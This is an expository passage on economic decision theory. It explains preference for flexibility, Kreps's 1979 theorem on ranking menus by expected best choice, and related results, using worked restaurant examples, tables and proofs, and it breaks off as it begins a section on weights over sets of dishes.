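# Preference for Flexibility and the Ranking of Menus by Expected Best Choice

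## What does it mean to value a menu by its expected best choice?

In economics and decision theory, a person has a preference for flexibility if she ranks every set of options at least as high as any smaller set inside it, usually because she does not yet know which option she will want when she has to choose. David Kreps formalized the idea in 1979, but economists had already used it for decades to explain why people hold cash or put off investments they cannot undo. Kreps showed when uncertainty about a person's own future tastes can explain her ranking of sets. In those cases, she ranks them as if she valued each set by how good she expects her best choice from it to be. Forty years later, the same calculation appeared in artificial intelligence research as "average optimal value", which some researchers use to measure an agent's power.

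### A restaurant first, a meal later

A diner chooses in two stages. In the afternoon she reserves a table at a restaurant, and in the evening she orders one dish there. Her afternoon choice is therefore between menus, where a menu is a nonempty set of options from which she will later choose exactly one. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, calls menus "opportunity sets." We write {steak} for a restaurant that serves only steak and {steak, chicken} for one that serves both, and we assume the restaurants are otherwise alike, including in price.

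It matters that the diner gets only one dish and picks it herself. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how a person who prefers x to y should rank {x}, {y} and {x, y}. They find a sensible interpretation for each of six different rankings. Two of these interpretations don't fit the diner's situation. If a random device makes the final pick, {x, y} falls between the other two. If x and y are unwelcome candidates for a committee and {x, y} means that both join, {x, y} comes last.

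A *preference relation* over menus records, for any two menus, whether the diner finds the first at least as good as the second. Economists usually require that she can compare any two menus and that her comparisons are transitive, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w. She is indifferent between two menus when each is at least as good as the other. A *utility function* assigns a number to each thing she compares. It is a *representation* of her preference if one menu gets at least as high a number as another exactly when she finds it at least as good. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 0.9 and 0.1 represent the same ranking of three menus as 3, 2 and 1. The numbers are a compact description of what she would choose, and nobody supposes that she has them in her head.

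### The diner who knows what she will want

Suppose first that she is certain in the afternoon of her taste in the evening. Let u(z) be the utility of dish z. Then a menu is as good as its best item:

v(x) = max u(z), over all z in x.

Barberà and colleagues call ranking menus by their best option the indirect-utility criterion. If a diner assigns steak a utility of 2 and chicken a utility of 1, then {steak} is worth 2, {chicken} is worth 1, and {steak, chicken} is worth 2. She would not walk an extra block to have chicken added to a menu that already offers steak.

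The same holds for any two menus x and y. The best item in their union comes from x or y, so the union is worth exactly as much as the better of the two. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, write this as a condition on preference: if x is at least as good as y, then she is indifferent between x and the union of x and y.

The condition also implies the formula, as Kreps observed for finitely many options. Suppose someone's ranking of menus obeys the condition, and she ranks {a} at least as high as {b} and {b} at least as high as {c}. By the condition, {a, b} is as good as {a}, so it is at least as good as {c}. Applying the condition again, {a, b, c} is as good as {a, b}, and hence as good as {a}. The same argument works for longer menus if we add the items one at a time from best to worst, so every menu is as good as its best item alone. An observer can therefore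 construct u from her ranking of one-item menus, and the formula will reproduce all her other comparisons.

### The diner who does not

Kreps's diner will probably want steak but may want chicken, and she strictly prefers a restaurant with both to one with steak alone. No single utility function for dishes can produce that ranking under the best-item rule, since {steak, chicken} would have to tie with either {steak} or {chicken}. Ahn and Sarver (2013) write that work on menu choice since Kreps has taken such a preference as a sign that the chooser anticipates uncertain future tastes.

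The formula that captures this is

v(x) = Σ π(s) max U(z, s), where the sum runs over s and the maximum over z in x.

Here, s is a possible future taste, π(s) is its probability, and U(z, s) is the utility of item z to someone with that taste. Valuing a menu by its *expected best choice* means finding the utility of the best item on the menu for each taste, then averaging those utilities, weighted by the probability of each taste.

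With Kreps's numbers, the diner will prefer steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. If the dish she turns out to want has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, then {steak} is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and {chicken} is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. With {steak, chicken} she gets the dish she wants either way, so that menu is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.

Suppose a kitchen also offers fish, a third dish not in Kreps's example, which she would rate at 0.5 in either mood.

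| Menu | Best utility if she wants steak (probability 0.9) | Best utility if she wants chicken (probability 0.1) | Expected best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| {chicken} | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| {fish} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {steak, fish} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she could have only one dish, she would much prefer fish to chicken. But adding chicken to a menu with only steak raises its value by 0.1, while adding fish raises it by only 0.05, because chicken is the best dish exactly when steak is a poor choice for her. If the menu already has both steak and chicken, adding fish doesn't raise its value at all. So her ranking of single dishes does not determine her ranking of menus.

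The central idea is that the formula takes the maximum in each mood before averaging over moods. Reversing the order, by averaging each dish over her moods and then taking the best average, gives the value of ordering in the afternoon. For {steak, chicken} that value is 0.9, since she would order steak and be wrong one time in ten. She gains 0.1 by choosing after she knows her mood. This gain can never be negative, because a diner who waits can always order the dish she would have ordered in the afternoon.

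### Why an extra option cannot hurt

Under this formula, adding options to a menu never lowers its value. This property is called *menu monotonicity*. To prove it, let every item of x also be in y.

1. For each taste s, the best item in y is at least as good as the best item in x, because the best item in x is also available in y.
2. Multiply each of these inequalities by π(s), which is not negative, and add them up: v(y) ≥ v(x).

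The argument holds for any number of tastes, whatever they are and however likely each one is. But in the evening the diner must pick the best item for the taste she then has, finding it must take her no effort, and the presence of the other items must not spoil it for her. The last requirement fails for people who foresee temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer model one who in the morning prefers a vegetarian restaurant because she expects to crave a hamburger at lunch.

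The inequality is also weak, since adding an option can leave a menu's value unchanged. This happened when fish was added to {steak, chicken}, and it would happen with a second identical steak. An extra option raises the value only if it is better than everything already on the menu under some taste that has positive probability.

### Flexibility before 1979

Most of the early writing on flexibility was about firms and planners. Around 1940 Albert Hart argued that a firm that expects to learn more should not reduce its forecasts to a single best estimate, because a plan suited to that estimate may be hard to change when new information arrives. In 1962 Marschak and Nelson compared first moves by the later choices each leaves open, which is close to comparing menus.

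Tjalling Koopmans moved the uncertainty from the world into the chooser's preferences. Koopmans (1962), *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper that appeared in print in 1964, considers a planner who does not want to fix today how she will rank things tomorrow. In the proceedings of a Vatican conference, *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described the 1962 paper as an attempt to formalize a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. In the discussion there, Koopmans spoke of a decision maker who gives up some immediate satisfaction "to leave open more doors in the future". The example was a stock of capital that can serve many kinds of production, even though a more specialized stock would be cheaper if one knew what the economy would need. Koopmans acknowledged that the idea was hard to formalize and that the 1962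 attempt had not gone far. This example is also harder than the restaurant one because general-purpose machines make more things but make some of them at greater cost, so neither choice of machines simply contains the other, and menu monotonicity alone cannot rank them.

Two papers from 1974 applied the idea. Steven Goldman used it to explain the demand for money, which people can later exchange for whatever they find they want. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the route of a highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she is not averse to risk.

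For example, suppose the highway is worth 10 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 16 or 0, with equal chances. If the planner waits, she will learn which before she has to decide. The forest's average value is 8, so a planner who works with averages builds the road. But felling the trees leaves her the menu {highway}, worth 10, while waiting leaves her {highway, forest}, worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13. She makes the reversal described above because she takes the maximum of the averages, 10, instead of the average of the maxima, 13. She should wait unless delay would lose her more than 3.

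The gain depends on the news arriving before the planner must decide. If she will learn nothing by then, waiting is worth only the larger of 10 and 8, and she may as well build. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility more generally to the amount of information the agent expects to receive, and apply this to holding liquid assets and delaying irreversible investment.

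### Uncertainty that the observer has to infer

In Henry's problem the analyst knows from the start what is uncertain. She writes down the possible values of the forest and their probabilities, and derives the case for keeping options open from them. Kreps instead started with the diner's ranking of restaurants, which is all the observer sees. The observer doesn't know what moods the diner might be in, or even that moods are the reason for the ranking. Later writers call the diner's possible tastes *subjective states* because the observer infers them from the ranking.

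*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a paper on menu choice, still lists uncertainty about future tastes and the expectation of learning about an objective state as separate reasons for valuing flexibility. Both have the same mathematical form, since U(z, s) can stand for how much the diner enjoys steak when she is in mood s or for how good the steak is when the world is in state s. Barberà and colleagues mention a further reason, that an option may no longer be available when the time comes. This also fits the formula if s is an evening on which the steak has run out and steak has a low utility in that state.

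A ranking of menus can take the expected-best-choice form even when the motive behind it has nothing to do with uncertainty. Barberà and colleagues discuss a rule, due to Pattanaik and Xu, that ranks menus by how many items they hold. The rule is meant to measure freedom of choice and ignores what the chooser likes. Suppose there are n dishes and n equally likely moods, and in each mood a different dish gives utility 1 and every other dish gives 0. A menu with k dishes is then worth k/n, so a longer menu is always worth more. Someone who counts options because she values freedom therefore ranks menus the same way as someone who has no idea what she will want for dinner, and we can't tell them apart by watching them choose restaurants. In his abstract, Kreps claims only that the diner behaves "as if" she were uncertain about her future tastes.

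The two-line proof starts from tastes and probabilities and shows that the ranking they generate is monotone. The harder problem is to start with a ranking and determine whether any tastes and probabilities would generate it. With a known taste, an observer could read the utilities off the one-item menus, but here those menus are not enough. Values of 0.9 for {steak} and 0.1 for {chicken} fit both Kreps's diner, who values the menu with both dishes at 1, and a diner who is certain to want steak, who values it at 0.9. Ten dishes make 1,023 menus, and one collection of tastes has to account for every comparison among them. Menu monotonicity does not guarantee that such a collection exists, so Kreps's theorem requires one further condition.

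## Which rankings of menus can uncertain future tastes explain?

The further condition concerns additions that bring no gain. If a diner gains nothing when a steak restaurant adds chicken to its menu, she should also gain nothing when a restaurant with steak and fish adds chicken. The same goes for any other restaurant that serves steak. To state this generally, let x ∪ x′ be the menu that holds every item of x and every item of x′. The condition is:

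If x ∪ x′ is exactly as good as x, then x ∪ x″ ∪ x′ is exactly as good as x ∪ x″, for every menu x″.

Later writers call this *ordinal submodularity*. Kreps proved that, with finitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking of menus has an expected-best-choice representation if and only if it satisfies menu monotonicity and ordinal submodularity.

Every ranking generated by tastes and probabilities meets both conditions. The two-line proof above establishes menu monotonicity. For ordinal submodularity, suppose that adding x′ to x leaves the average unchanged.

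1. An addition cannot lower the best available utility under any taste, so no loss under one taste can offset a gain under another. The best utility must therefore stay the same under every taste that has positive probability.
2. So under each of those tastes, something in x is at least as good as everything in x′.
3. That item is also in x ∪ x″, so adding x′ to x ∪ x″ cannot bring a gain either.

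The other direction is harder, because it requires us to build tastes for someone when all we have is her ranking.

### A monotone ranking that no tastes can produce

Suppose a diner finds every menu of one or two dishes equally good, but strictly prefers the menu with steak, chicken and fish. Her ranking is complete, transitive and monotone. If she ranked menus by expected best choice, the tie between {steak} and {steak, chicken} would mean that steak is at least as good as chicken under every taste she might have. Adding chicken to {steak, fish} would then make the menu no better, but she strictly prefers the full menu, so no tastes and probabilities can generate her ranking. Ordinal submodularity holds trivially when there are only two options, so three is the smallest number with which a monotone ranking can violate it.

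A diner might instead find any two of three dishes as good as all three, and any single dish worse. This ranking, an example in Nehring and Puppe's (1999) *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, does have a representation. She could have three equally likely moods, each of which makes her dislike a different dish and like the other two equally. She then dislikes any single dish in one mood out of three, but any two dishes always include one she likes. The gain comes with the second dish here and with the third in the counterexample. Uncertain tastes can explain the first pattern because a dish that improves a small menu may add nothing to a larger one. They can't explain the second, because a dish that adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing after the menu grows.

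Nehring and Puppe call the condition contraction consistency and state it in this form: if adding an item improves a menu, adding it must also improve every smaller menu inside that one. For monotone, transitive rankings, this is equivalent to ordinal submodularity. They also defend it without mentioning tastes. If someone values the diversity of her options, a dish that adds diversity to a long menu must also add diversity to any part of that menu, because every kind of diversity in the part is already in the whole.

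The condition is named after submodularity, a property of numerical functions. A function on menus is submodular if the gain from adding an item never grows as other items are added to the menu. The ordinal condition requires only that a gain of zero stays zero. *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (2008) compares several such conditions, including two essentially due to Kreps and one adapted from Milgrom and Shannon. It shows that these three are equivalent for transitive, monotone rankings.

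### Other formulas for the counterexample

A different attitude to uncertainty can explain the diner who only values the complete menu. Suppose she has three possible moods and in each of them a different dish gives utility 1 and the others 0. Instead of averaging over the moods, she values a menu by the mood in which it serves her worst:

v(x) = min over s of (max U(z, s) over z in x).

Suppose a diner values each menu by its best dish in the mood that the menu suits least. Any menu that lacks a dish is then worth 0, since she might want that dish, and the full menu is worth 1. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that every monotone ranking with a utility representation has a worst-case formula of this kind.

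A simple construction shows why. Take any numbers v that represent a monotone ranking of finitely many menus. For each menu y, invent a mood in which every item of y has utility v(y) and every other item has some very high utility. A menu x then gets v(x) in the mood invented for x. It gets at least v(x) in the mood for any larger menu containing x, by monotonicity, and the very high number in every other mood. Its worst case is therefore v(x). *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2005) describes a result of Haluk Ergin's that costs of thinking can also account for every monotone ranking of menus drawn from finitely many options.

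The sum can also fit the counterexample if some moods count negatively. Suppose we add her best utilities in the three moods in which only one dish satisfies her, and subtract her best utilities in three other moods, one for each pair of dishes, in which either dish in the pair satisfies her. A single dish then scores 1 − 2 = −1, a pair scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the full menu scores 3 − 3 = 0, as the counterexample requires. Economists interpret a mood that counts negatively as one in which she will want something she would now prefer to be unable to get, such as a temptation.

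If the formula may include such moods, every ranking of the menus from a finite set has an additive formula, whether or not the ranking is monotone, as Gorno (2010) proved in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022) show in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications* that 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) moods are always enough for n options, or 14 moods for three dishes. So the theorem rules out some rankings only because expected best choice gives every taste a positive weight.

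### How little the conditions demand

Even with positive weights, the theorem allows many rankings. Both conditions concern only what happens when a menu grows, so they don't directly restrict how a diner compares {fish} with {steak, chicken}, where neither menu contains the other. Nehring and Puppe omit such comparisons and still derive a set of possible tastes from the rest.

If a diner always strictly prefers a menu with an extra dish, then adding x′ to x leaves her no better off only when x already contains all of x′. Ordinal submodularity then holds automatically, so some collection of tastes explains her ranking, however she compares menus that don't overlap. One example is a diner who ranks menus by their number of dishes.

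An observer can therefore refute the explanation in only two ways. She can find a menu that the diner ranks below one of its subsets, which violates menu monotonicity. Or she can find dishes that the diner is exactly indifferent to adding to one menu but strictly prefers to add to a larger menu containing it. Menu monotonicity is easier to test in practice, because exact indifference is hard to establish from people's choices when someone who is indifferent still has to pick something.

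### Building tastes from the ranking

The proof of the theorem is constructive. Kreps starts by saying that a menu x *dominates* x′ when x ∪ x′ is exactly as good as x. This is a stronger relation than being at least as good. The diner who ranks {steak, chicken} above {steak}, and {steak} above {chicken}, doesn't have a preference in which {steak} dominates {chicken}, because she would like to have chicken available as well.

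Let f(x) be the union of all the menus that x dominates, which includes x itself. Then x also dominates f(x) as a whole. Suppose we add the dominated menus to x one at a time. Each would add nothing to x alone, so by ordinal submodularity it adds nothing to the larger menu built so far. Hence f(x) is the largest menu that x dominates, and it is exactly as good as x. This step fails in the counterexample, where {steak} dominates both {chicken} and {fish}, but adding both to steak brings a gain.

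Call a menu *closed* if f(x) = x, which means that every item not on it would improve it. Each closed menu s becomes a subjective state. In that state, every item in s has the same negative utility w(s), and every other item has utility 0. We can think of s as the list of dishes that would disappoint her in a particular mood. A menu disappoints her in that mood only if all its items are on the list, so adding up the best utilities over all the states gives

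v(x) = Σ w(s), where the sum runs over the closed menus s that contain x.

It remains to choose the weights w(s) so that v puts the menus in the right order. Two facts make this possible.

- Every closed menu that contains x also contains f(x). By ordinal submodularity, whatever is redundant beside x is redundant beside any larger menu s, and a closed s already includes everything that is redundant beside it. So x and f(x) get the same value, as they should, and we only have to get the closed menus in order.
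- If one closed menu lies strictly inside another, the larger one is strictly better. If they were tied, the smaller would dominate the larger, and since it is closed it would have to contain it.

We assign weights from the top of the ranking down. The menu of all options is closed and better than every other closed menu, and it can have any negative weight. When we reach a lower closed menu, every closed menu that strictly contains it ranks higher and so already has a weight. Its value is the sum of those weights plus its own weight, which we can make as negative as we like. If several closed menus tie, we choose one value for all of them. That value must be below every value assigned so far. It must also be below the sum of existing weights for each tied menu, so that each gets a negative weight. There are finitely many menus, so the procedure ends, and the resulting values reproduce the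 whole ranking.

For the diner who ranks {steak, chicken} above {steak} above {chicken}, all three menus are closed. We give the full menu and {steak} a weight of −1 each, and {chicken} a weight of −2. The full menu is contained only in itself, so its value is −1. The menu {steak} is contained in itself and the full menu, so its value is −1 − 1 = −2. Likewise, {chicken} is contained in itself and the full menu, so its value is −2 − 1 = −3.

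We can turn these numbers into an average over moods. In the state for the full menu, either dish disappoints her, so that state doesn't affect the ranking. In the state for {chicken}, chicken disappoints her and steak doesn't, so this is the mood for steak. It has twice the weight of the mood for chicken. If we add 4 to every value and divide by 3, the full menu is worth 1, {steak} is worth 2/3 and {chicken} is worth 1/3. These are the expected values of the best choice from each menu for someone who will want steak with probability 2/3. The probability of 0.9 in Kreps's example gives the same ranking.

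### A longer example

The procedure involves more steps when fish is added as a third dish. The diner in the earlier table wants steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and rates fish at 0.5 in either mood. She therefore values {chicken, fish} at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Suppose an observer knows only how she ranks the seven menus. She is indifferent between {steak, chicken} and the full menu, so {steak, chicken} makes fish redundant and is not closed. The other six menus are closed.

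| Closed menu, best first | Sum of weights of larger closed menus containing it | Its own weight | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| {steak, fish} | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| {steak} | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| {chicken, fish} | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| {fish} | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| {chicken} | −4 | −3 | −7 |

The value can't be −5 because the larger menus containing {fish} already contribute −5, and {fish} needs a negative weight of its own. The remaining menu, {steak, chicken}, lies inside only the full menu, so its value is −1 and it ties with the full menu, as it should.

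This diner had two moods, but the construction has produced five states, not counting the one for the full menu, and each only divides the dishes into good and bad. Nehring and Puppe show how to combine such states into richer tastes when their closed menus are nested. For example, {steak} lies inside {steak, fish}, and each of these menus lists the dishes that disappoint in its state. Steak is on both lists, fish is on one and chicken is on neither, so together they describe a taste for chicken first, fish second and steak last. In the same way, {chicken} and {chicken, fish} describe a taste for steak first, fish second and chicken last. These two rankings are the diner's original moods.

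That leaves {fish}, which is the intersection of {steak, fish} and {chicken, fish}. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show that a closed menu that is an intersection of other closed menus needs no taste of its own if we only want to reproduce f, the record of which menus make which items redundant. Once all such menus are set aside, the smallest number of tastes that can reproduce f is the size of the largest group of remaining closed menus in which none contains another. Here that number is two.

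Mathematicians call f a *closure operator*, which means that it maps each set to one that contains it, preserves containment between sets, and changes nothing when applied a second time. Kreps used f as a step in the proof, and later work has studied it directly. In *Closure and preferences*, Chambers, Miller and Yenmez (2020) drop the assumption that a person can compare every pair of menus. They find that her preference satisfies Kreps's axiom, along with a few mild conditions, exactly when there is some closure operator for which she finds x at least as good as y whenever the closure of x contains the closure of y, and only then. This means that she finds x at least as good as y only if x makes everything in y redundant. If neither menu makes everything in the other redundant, she leaves the pair unranked.

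The construction also works when only some menus are available, assuming that the union of any two available menus is available too, because it compares x with x ∪ x′. Lahiri (2015), in *A Teaching Note on a Theorem due to Kreps (1979)*, presents the proof for a person who chooses something for the present along with a menu for later, and makes this assumption about the menus that can accompany each present choice.

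### What "as if" means here

We built the five states in the table from closed menus, and the diner had never thought about any of them. Kreps warned that the person need not have the theorem's states in mind.

The warning matters most when a person values flexibility because she can't imagine what might happen. In 2001, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, took up Kreps's 1992 proposal to reinterpret the theorem as describing unforeseen contingencies. One of their examples of a menu is an allocation of control rights in a firm, since it limits what the holder can do later. Someone might want broad control rights because she knows that her list of possible problems is incomplete. If her ranking meets the two conditions, we can describe her as having a complete list of future preferences, which is strange because her difficulty is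 that she has no such list. Dekel and colleagues remain agnostic about whether she foresees the possibilities in the formula, so the description may be literally true of her or only a convenient model of someone who can't imagine what will happen.

The tastes need not be predictions, and Nehring and Puppe prefer to call them viewpoints. A person may want an option because it would be best according to a preference she regards as reasonable, even if she is sure she will never have that preference. She may also enjoy fantasizing about doing many different things that she knows she won't do.

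They suggest a way to separate some of these interpretations. If preferring steak to chicken and preferring chicken to steak are both reasonable, then being indifferent between them should be reasonable too. More generally, a set of reasonable preferences should include the compromises between its members, which they model as weighted averages of utility functions. Predicted tastes don't have to include these compromises, since a diner can be sure that she will strongly want one of the two dishes without knowing which.

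A set of viewpoints that includes all such compromises exists only if the ranking satisfies a further condition. Roughly, if a menu loses nothing when we remove either one of two items, it must also lose nothing when we remove both, unless the two items are equally good from every viewpoint. The diner who finds any two dishes as good as three violates this, because her menu loses nothing if we remove either the chicken or the fish but gets worse if we remove both. Her ranking could come from uncertainty about which dish she won't want to eat, but on Nehring and Puppe's proposal it could not come from giving weight to every reasonable view.

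### Does she have to add?

Kreps also considered a looser formula, which finds the best item under each taste but doesn't require us to add the results:

v(x) = u(best utility in x under taste 1, best utility in x under taste 2, …).

Here u can be any strictly increasing function, so v rises whenever one of the best utilities rises and none falls. Economists call this an *ordinal representation* and the version with a sum an *additive* one. Addition is one of many strictly increasing ways to combine numbers, so we might expect the ordinal formula to fit more rankings.

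With finitely many options, ordinal representations fit exactly the same rankings as additive ones. Any ranking with an ordinal representation is monotone, because enlarging a menu never lowers the best utility under any taste. It also satisfies ordinal submodularity. If x and x ∪ x′ tie, adding x′ cannot have raised the best utility under any taste, since u would have risen too, and the rest of the earlier argument applies. Because the ranking meets both conditions, the construction from closed menus gives it an additive formula. The pessimistic formula is not a counterexample, because the minimum is not strictly increasing and so can stay the same when the best utility under one taste rises.

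Dekel and colleagues give the example of a diner who multiplies the best utilities under two of her tastes and adds the best utility under a third. Suppose that steak has utilities 2, 1 and 1 under the three tastes, chicken has 1, 2 and 1, and fish has 1, 1 and 2. Then {steak, chicken} is worth 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, while {steak, fish} is worth 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. No sum over these three tastes can reproduce her ranking. She is indifferent between the single dishes, so each taste would have to contribute equally to the sum, but then all the pairs would tie too.

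But a sum over three different tastes works, for example if the utilities under those tastes are 3, 0 and 4 for steak, 0, 3 and 4 for chicken, and 1, 1 and 5 for fish.

| Menu | Value by multiplying and adding | Value as a sum with the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Any single dish | 3 | 7 |
| {steak, fish} or {chicken, fish} | 4 | 9 |
| {steak, chicken} | 5 | 10 |
| All three dishes | 6 | 11 |

The menus are in the same order in both columns, so an observer who sees only her ranking can't tell whether she multiplies or adds. Both rules can produce the same ranking because the tastes are not fixed in advance. Kreps's Theorem 2 characterizes the changes in the set of tastes that preserve a ranking, but Dekel and colleagues know of no simple or useful way to state them.

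### Infinitely many options

The procedure for choosing weights requires a finite number of menus. For infinite sets of options, *Preference for Flexibility*, a later chapter on the ordinal formula, proves that a representation exists when the options form a compact metric space, such as a line segment with its endpoints. In that representation, utility is continuous under each taste, so every compact menu has a best item for each taste. The function that combines the utilities is also continuous.

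Kreps showed that with infinitely many options, a ranking can have an ordinal representation but no additive one. To illustrate, suppose a diner will choose one item from a finite menu. The possible items are a cake, wines numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each better than the one before, and a grand wine better than all the numbered ones. She ranks menus by their best wine. If two menus have equally good best wines, she prefers one with cake to one without.

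Two tastes are enough for an ordinal representation. When she is in the mood for wine, wine n has utility 1 − 1/n, the grand wine has 1 and the cake has 0. When she is in the mood for cake, the cake has utility 1 and every wine has 0. A menu's combined value is its best utility in the mood for wine, plus a bonus if it includes cake. The bonus is half the utility gap in that mood between the menu's best wine and the next one up. If the best wine is the grand wine, there is no next one and the bonus can be 1. The bonus is never large enough to lift a menu above one with better wine, so these values reproduce her ranking.

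Now suppose that she also has an additive representation, and let D be the gain in value from adding cake to the menu with only the grand wine. D is greater than 0 because she strictly prefers to have the cake. Under any taste, adding cake to a menu raises the best utility by at least as much as adding it to a larger menu that contains the first, so the same is true of the sum over tastes. Adding wine n to the menu with the grand wine makes no difference to her, with or without cake, so cake still adds D there. Cake must therefore add at least D to the menu with only wine n, for every n.

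But she prefers wine n + 1 alone to wine n with cake, so each step up the wine list must raise the value by more than D. There are infinitely many steps, and the grand wine is above all of them, so no finite value is high enough for it.

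## How much is one more option worth?

In the diner's first table, adding chicken to a steak menu improved it twice as much as adding fish did, but her ranking of menus doesn't show the sizes of these gains. We will assume for now that we know her tastes and their probabilities, so we can compute the gains.

### The same option adds less to a longer menu

Expected best choice is submodular, which means that an option never adds more to a menu than it adds to a smaller menu inside it. The proof compares the gain from adding the same option z to a menu x and to a menu y that contains every item of x.

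1. In taste s, adding z to x raises the best available utility only if z is better than everything in x. The rise is then the difference between z and the best item in x.
2. The best item in y is at least as good as the best item in x, so z has more to beat in y. It raises the best utility there by the same amount or less.
3. This holds for every taste, so it also holds for the average: v(y ∪ {z}) − v(y) ≤ v(x ∪ {z}) − v(x).

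For example, chicken adds 0.1 to the value of {steak} but only 0.05 to the value of {steak, fish}, because when the diner wants chicken and can't have it, fish already makes up half the loss.

Auction theory uses the same property for bidders who keep everything they win. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder's values are submodular exactly when no items complement each other, whatever she already owns. A left shoe and a right shoe can violate this condition in an auction, but not on a menu, where the chooser takes only one item. A menu would have to list the pair as a separate item.

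### Number and variety

To see how quickly the gains shrink, suppose that the utility of each option is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the options are independent, so that learning the utility of one gives no information about the others. The best of n options is below some number t only if all n are below t, which has probability tⁿ. The expected best choice is therefore

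∫₀¹ (1 − tⁿ) dt = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

One option is worth 1/2, two are worth 2/3 and three are worth 3/4. The second option adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and the tenth adds only 1/110.

These figures depend on the options' utilities being independent. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so two options of this kind are worth 1/2 plus half the average distance between their utilities. If they are duplicates, the distance is always 0 and the menu is worth 1/2. If they are independent, the average distance is 1/3 and the menu is worth 2/3. If they are opposed, so that one has utility u whenever the other has 1 − u, the average distance is 1/2 and the menu is worth 3/4, the same as a menu of three independent options.

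Two options of this kind can together be worth at most 3/4. With n options, the probability that at least one exceeds t is at most n(1 − t), and it can't exceed 1. Integrating the smaller of these two bounds over t from 0 to 1 gives a maximum value of 1 − 1/(2n). The options reach this maximum if exactly one of them is always in the top 1/n of its range.

| Number of options | All duplicates | Independent | As different as possible |
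|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 7/8 |

The value of a menu depends on the variety of its options as well as their number. Counting options ranks menus correctly if the options are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their names wouldn't change the joint probabilities of their utilities, and if each extra option adds some value. Otherwise counting can give the wrong order, for example when two dishes that suit opposite tastes are worth more than any number of identical steaks.

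Variety also means that each new dish need not add less than the one before. If a restaurant with one steak on its menu adds an identical steak, the menu's value does not change. If it then adds a dish that is exactly opposed to steak, the value rises by 1/4. This is consistent with submodularity, which compares what the same dish adds to different menus, because the opposed dish would also have added 1/4 to the menu with one steak.

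In general, we can't work out the variety of a long menu from the distances between pairs of options. Suppose two diners, Ann and Beth, each have four equally likely moods, and each of three dishes gives a diner utility 1 or 0 depending on her mood. For each pair of dishes, Ann has one mood in which only those two satisfy her, and in her fourth mood no dish does. For each dish, Beth has one mood in which only that dish satisfies her, and in her fourth mood any dish does. Both value each dish alone at 1/2 and each pair at 3/4, but Ann values the menu of all three at 3/4 and Beth values it at 1.

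The same problem arises in measuring biodiversity. *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) defines the diversity of a set of species as the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one species in the set has. Pairwise dissimilarities do determine the diversity of every set when the species form a hierarchy, like a family tree, or lie along a line (Nehring and Puppe, 2003).

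### Giving the gains a meaning

So far we have treated the numbers as known, but the size of a gain has no meaning if an observer sees only the ranking of menus. If someone ranks menus by length, the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, with equal gains, fit that ranking as well as 1, 4, 9 and so on, with growing gains. Chambers and Echenique make this criticism of supermodularity, the opposite property, in which gains grow. Economists have long used it to express the idea that goods complement each other, but it has no observable consequences in many models that use only the order of preferences. Shrinking gains, or submodularity, are hardly more informative, because every ranking of finitely many menus that meets Kreps's conditions has an expected-best-choice formula, and such a formula is always submodular.

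In *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, Nehring (1999) makes the gains observable by asking the diner to choose under a second type of uncertainty. In Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, an *act* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Nehring uses menus as the outcomes. One act might send the diner to a restaurant with three dishes if a coin lands heads and to one with a single dish if it lands tails. When she chooses an act, she doesn't know where she will eat or what she will want when she gets there.

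If her choices among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, she behaves as if she assigned probabilities to the states and values to the menus, and chose the act with the highest expected value. We can choose the zero and the unit of these values, as with temperature, but we can't otherwise change them. If she is indifferent between a restaurant that certainly has two dishes and the coin toss between one dish and three, then the second dish adds as much value as the third.

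Savage's axioms don't restrict which values she gives to menus. She could assign 1 to the full menu and 0 to every other menu. Nehring therefore needs a further axiom to ensure that each menu's value is the expected value of the best choice from it. This axiom is easiest to understand by breaking the values into parts.

### Weights on sets of dishes

We can write any values for finitely many menus as

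v(x) = Σ w(S), where the sum runs over the sets S that share at least one item with x.

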